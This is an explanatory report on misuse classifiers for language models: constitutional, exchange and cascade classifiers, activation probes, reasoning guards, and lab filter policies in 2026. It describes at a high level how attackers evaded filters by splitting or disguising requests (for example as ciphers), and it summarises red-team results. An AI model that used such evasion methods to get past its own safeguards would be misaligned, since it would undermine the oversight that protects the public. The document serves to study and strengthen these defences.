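The first system, Constitutional Classifiers, started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should block and allow. The system dealt mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Language models wrote training examples of both blocked and allowed content, then reworded and translated them to cover more ways of saying the same thing.

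The rules about permitted content add harmless chemistry to the training data, so chemical vocabulary predicts harm less reliably. This is looser than HaloGuard's pairing because it balances harmful and harmless examples by subject rather than prompt by prompt. Rewording and translating examples helps only if the harmless ones are reworded and translated too, as shown by an early version of HaloGuard that flagged Chinese text.

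Anthropic trained one classifier to read the user's prompt and another to read the response as the model wrote it. Together they cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

### Reading the response together with the prompt

Attackers got past the two filters by splitting or disguising a request so that neither the prompt nor the response looked harmful by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement in three steps, beginning with an "exchange classifier". This classifier first judges the prompt alone. Then, every few tokens as the model writes, it judges the response so far together with the prompt.

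The exchange classifier has more evidence because the question can change the meaning of words in the response. It could also learn a new shortcut, judging responses largely by their prompts, as HaloGuard 2.0 did. Anthropic's team used its existing prompt classifier as the exchange classifier without training it on exchanges. Testing it on pairs of safe and harmful responses to the same prompt would show how much its judgments depend on the response, but the team did not report such a test.

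To measure robustness, Anthropic paid people to try to get the system to answer eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. Attackers found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts on the earlier design, which Anthropic had rebuilt for the comparison, and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier.

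The rate fell by about half, but the numbers are small. If the two designs were equally vulnerable and each attempt were independent, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. The two designs also protected different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt this made much difference.

### Screening everything cheaply first

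The exchange classifier needed 50 percent more computing power than the earlier pair of filters, so in the second step the team put a classifier about a third of its size in front of it. The smaller classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the larger one, which makes the decision.

A false positive in the first stage now uses extra computing time instead of causing a refusal, so the operator can set its threshold low. A miss is more serious, because the second stage never receives the exchange. If the first stage catches 98 percent of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95 percent of those, the system catches about 93 percent. The team set the first threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks, which sent about 10 percent of traffic to the second stage.

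This system used 5.4 times less computing power than the single exchange classifier. A newer, better optimised second-stage model accounts for a factor of three, and the screening accounts for the other factor of about 1.8. The small classifier still had to process everything, which took 77 percent of the computing power the system used.

### A probe on the model's own activations

In the third step, the team replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, the kind of simple classifier that Kale and Vishwanath studied for prompt injections. The answering model computes internal activations for every token anyway, and the probe reuses them. Its estimate after token t is

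p(harmful) = σ(W · ψₜ + b).

Here ψₜ contains the activations from all the model's layers at that token, W and b are the weights and constant set by training, and σ is the sigmoid function. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that computing this formula for a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

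A single odd token could set off such a probe, so training averages the scores of 16 tokens before converting them to a probability. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is about −1.4, which gives a probability of 20 percent, compared with more than 99.9 percent for the odd token alone.

The labels cause another difficulty, because each one describes a whole exchange. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless sentences and then diverge, and ordinary training would push the probe towards 50 percent on the shared opening. The team therefore weighted the loss at each token by

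wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z/τ),

where z is the averaged score, τ is a constant that they set to 1, and the sum runs over all tokens in the exchange. In a harmful exchange with scores of −3, −3 and 2, the last token gets almost 99 percent of the weight, so the probe pays almost no penalty for judging the opening harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts most of the weight on the worst false alarm.

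The weighting allows the probe's score to stay low until the harm appears, but does not require this. A probe that gives a high score from the first word of a harmful exchange also has a low loss. Relying on the prompt would raise the loss only if the training data included harmless responses to similar prompts.

The probe nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had attacked earlier systems. The team had kept these people's exchanges out of the training data. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, so it may treat scientific subject matter as a sign of harm.

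### Why a combination can beat either part

In the final system, the probe reads everything and passes on about 5.5 percent of exchanges. For those, a text classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 computes its own score, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 · probe + 0.45 · text classifier.

If the probe's score is 2 and the text classifier's is −3, the result is −0.25. With a threshold of zero, the exchange would pass even though the probe alone would have flagged it.

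The benefit depends on the two guards making different errors. Suppose each misses 10 percent of harmful exchanges. If a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, both miss only 1 percent of them. If both depend on the same surface cue, they could miss the same 10 percent. Flagging an exchange whenever either guard does would include the false positives of both, and averaging their scores avoids many of these.

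An invented case shows how quickly the gain shrinks when the errors overlap. Each guard's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless text and 3 for harmful text. The operator averages the two scores and sets the threshold to flag 0.1 percent of harmless text:

| Guards | Correlation between their scores, within each class | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One guard | | 46% |
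| Two guards | 0.8 | 53% |
| Two guards | 0.5 | 65% |
| Two guards | 0 (independent) | 88% |

The errors of the probe and the text classifier seem to overlap less than those of two text classifiers, though real errors are never fully independent. On the attack exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with the larger text classifier's scores than the smaller text classifier's scores did. Adding the probe to the larger text classifier also stopped more attacks than adding the smaller one. The team chose the mixing weights on the same exchanges that it used for the comparison, which makes every combination look better than it should, though equal weights worked almost as well for the probe.

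Cunningham and colleagues give these correlations only for attack attempts, but how much the combination reduces false positives depends on how often the probe and the text classifier wrongly flag the same harmless requests.

Both parts also learned from synthetic data made from a constitution. In the main experiments, the probe was trained on scores from a separate text classifier, so it could also learn that classifier's shortcuts. If a phrase or subject consistently appeared with harmful content in the shared data, both parts could make the same error, and averaging their outputs would not remove it.

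### What the attack tests measured

The four designs compare as follows, with computing cost relative to the rebuilt first design:

| Design | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
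| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The published 40-fold reduction in computation is measured against the exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of the four. The reduction from the first design is about 29-fold. Anthropic puts the final system's computation at about 1 percent of what is needed to run Claude Opus 4, so an operator no longer has much reason to leave such a guard out.

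The refusal rate of 0.05 percent comes from one month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025, which the system scored without blocking. Anthropic calls this an 87 percent drop from the original 0.38 percent, but the drop is only about a third when measured against the rebuilt version of the first design, which refused 0.073 percent. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The designs guarded different models at different times, so differences in the queries may explain part of these gaps.

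The system flagged 0.05 percent of all queries. Some of those may have been harmful, so this figure is roughly an upper limit on the false positive rate. But an average over all traffic can hide a much higher refusal rate for a few users. At 0.05 percent, the system would refuse 500 of every million queries. If 10,000 of the million were about biology or chemistry and all 500 refusals were among them, the system would refuse 5 percent of those questions.

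In an estimated 1,736 hours of attack testing, nobody found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight questions. The rate of one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is the lowest in the table, but it is based on a single event. If the attempts are independent, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028 per thousand, above the 0.019 measured for the first design. After participants in the paid programme found no universal methods against the third design, skilled attackers outside the programme found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

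A classifier can resist attackers and still depend on surface cues. A guard that blocks anything unusual would do very well in this kind of test, as it would with disguised prompts. Cunningham and colleagues expected the exchange classifier to improve partly because disguised responses often resemble ciphers, which their classifiers are trained to block. In that case, the response's format contributes to the classifier's decision. The low refusal rate shows that this does little harm to ordinary users, but harmless ciphers are so rare in ordinary traffic that a guard could block them all without noticeably changing the rate.

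The team did not remove or insert single cues, use placebo edits or test matched pairs. Anthropic argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's internal representations much less easily than its output. That may be true of deliberate attacks, but a classifier that reads activations can still learn shortcuts, as Kale and Vishwanath's prompt-injection probes did. Cunningham and colleagues suggest reducing their system's false positives with synthetic examples that teach the intended boundary.

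### Does it help to reason before the verdict?

Another way to use computing power is to have the guard write out its reasoning before its verdict, as GuardReasoner does. In principle, a guard that has to explain what a user wants should be less likely to base its verdict on an alarming word alone. Na used GuardReasoner's training set to test whether the reasoning improves accuracy.

Na's own guard, LeanGuard, has 395 million parameters. It processes the whole text in one pass, without generating any text, and performs the same three classification tasks as WildGuard. Its F1, averaged over the three tasks and three training runs, is 82.9, compared with 82.1 for GuardReasoner with 1.24 billion parameters and 82.5 with 3 billion. Na estimates that the smaller GuardReasoner needs about 100 times as much computation per verdict as LeanGuard.

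LeanGuard starts from a different and newer kind of language model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the reasoning. For that, Na trained the same base model twice on the same data, once to write the reasoning and the labels and once to write the labels alone:

| Base model | With reasoning | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1.24 billion parameters | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5, 220 million parameters | 72.97 | 80.02 |

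The reasoning made no difference for Llama. It made T5 considerably worse, but Na attributes this to the way such models generate text and gives the result little weight. Both versions of Llama were trained on the data only once, so longer or better training might still help. The result also applies only to models trained to imitate written reasoning, not to large models that learned to reason by other methods.

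Na suggests that the reasoning guard reaches a verdict first and then writes a justification. When the guard wrote its reasoning several times for the same input, the majority verdict changed in only 5 percent of cases. A probe on its activations gave "harmful" an average confidence of about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the end.

Neither result settles whether the reasoning is necessary. A model that solves a sum step by step can get the same answer each time and still need the steps. Average confidence can stay at 0.67 while individual verdicts shift in both directions. The comparison on one base model is better evidence because it directly measures what is lost when the reasoning is left out.

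The difference was much larger at a low false-positive rate. With thresholds set to flag 1 percent of harmless text, LeanGuard caught 44.8 percent of harmful text and GuardReasoner, the reasoning guard, caught 10.1 percent. A reasoning guard writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and that reasoning already favors one side, so nearly all its scores are close to 0 or 1. Its confident mistakes therefore score about the same as its correct verdicts, and raising the threshold cannot separate them. But the two guards use different base models, which may have contributed to the difference.

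LeanGuard also tolerated wrong labels well, with its F1 falling only from 83.0 to 80.6 when 30 percent of its training labels were corrupted at random. Na did not corrupt the reasoning guard's labels in the same way, so the figures cannot show which kind of guard tolerates wrong labels better. They also cannot show whether LeanGuard resists learning shortcuts, because random errors are equally likely in texts with and without a given cue, and so weaken the cue's link with harm instead of creating one.

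Na did not edit surface cues in any experiment, so whether reasoning reduces dependence on them remains open. Refusal phrases misled GuardReasoner despite its written reasoning. Na suggests that reasoning showed no benefit because current benchmarks may be too easy. If a shortcut is enough to do well on a test set, careful reasoning about intent can't raise the score much. Written reasoning can still help an operator review a decision, but reasoning written after the verdict may omit the cue that produced it.

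### Misuse filters at the large laboratories in 2026

The 0.05 percent figure comes from one constitution, one model and one month of traffic. The rate can change a lot when the rules change, as Anthropic later found with Claude Fable 5. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company at first had its classifiers flag almost all biology questions. Flagged questions went to Opus 5, an older and less capable model, rather than being refused.

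Anthropic knew this would produce many false positives. Its tests had found that Fable 5 could give someone trying to build a biological weapon significant help they could not get elsewhere. In August 2026, after several weeks of rewriting the constitution, Anthropic announced that biology-related handovers had fallen by about 85 percent. Questions about symptoms, lab results and basic biology now get through far more often, but work in fields such as virology and toxicology is still restricted.

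The original filter judged by subject matter, much like a guard that relies on keywords, but it did so because Anthropic had chosen a broad rule. Cue ablation would not have found an error in the classifier, and the fix was to change the rule. The 85 percent figure covers all handovers, not just mistaken ones, and does not measure how many dangerous requests the new version lets through.

Some of the remaining false positives may be unavoidable. Constantin points out that developing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. A legitimate researcher and an attacker could send the same text, and training a classifier on more text would not help it tell them apart. The operator would need to know something about the user, or accept either blocking the researcher or answering the attacker.

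OpenAI also screens in stages. Cunningham and colleagues cite its 2025 reports on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, which describe a fast first classifier that decides only whether a text is about biology, and a second check, which takes more compute, for the texts it selects. Relying on the subject does little harm at this stage, because a selected text gets a further check instead of a refusal. However, the first classifier might not recognise a harmful request as biology if the request avoids the usual vocabulary, and the second check would then never run. Anthropic's first stage looks for attempts at misuse instead of a topic, but any first stage can miss harmful texts, which then skip the second check.

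In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to the passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues more generally that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers use and how they test them.

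It is unclear from the quotation whether the classifiers missed too much misuse or blocked too much legitimate work. Its wording suggests that classifiers must meet a higher standard as the model becomes more capable. A classifier that misses one dangerous request in a hundred allows more harm when the model can give better answers.
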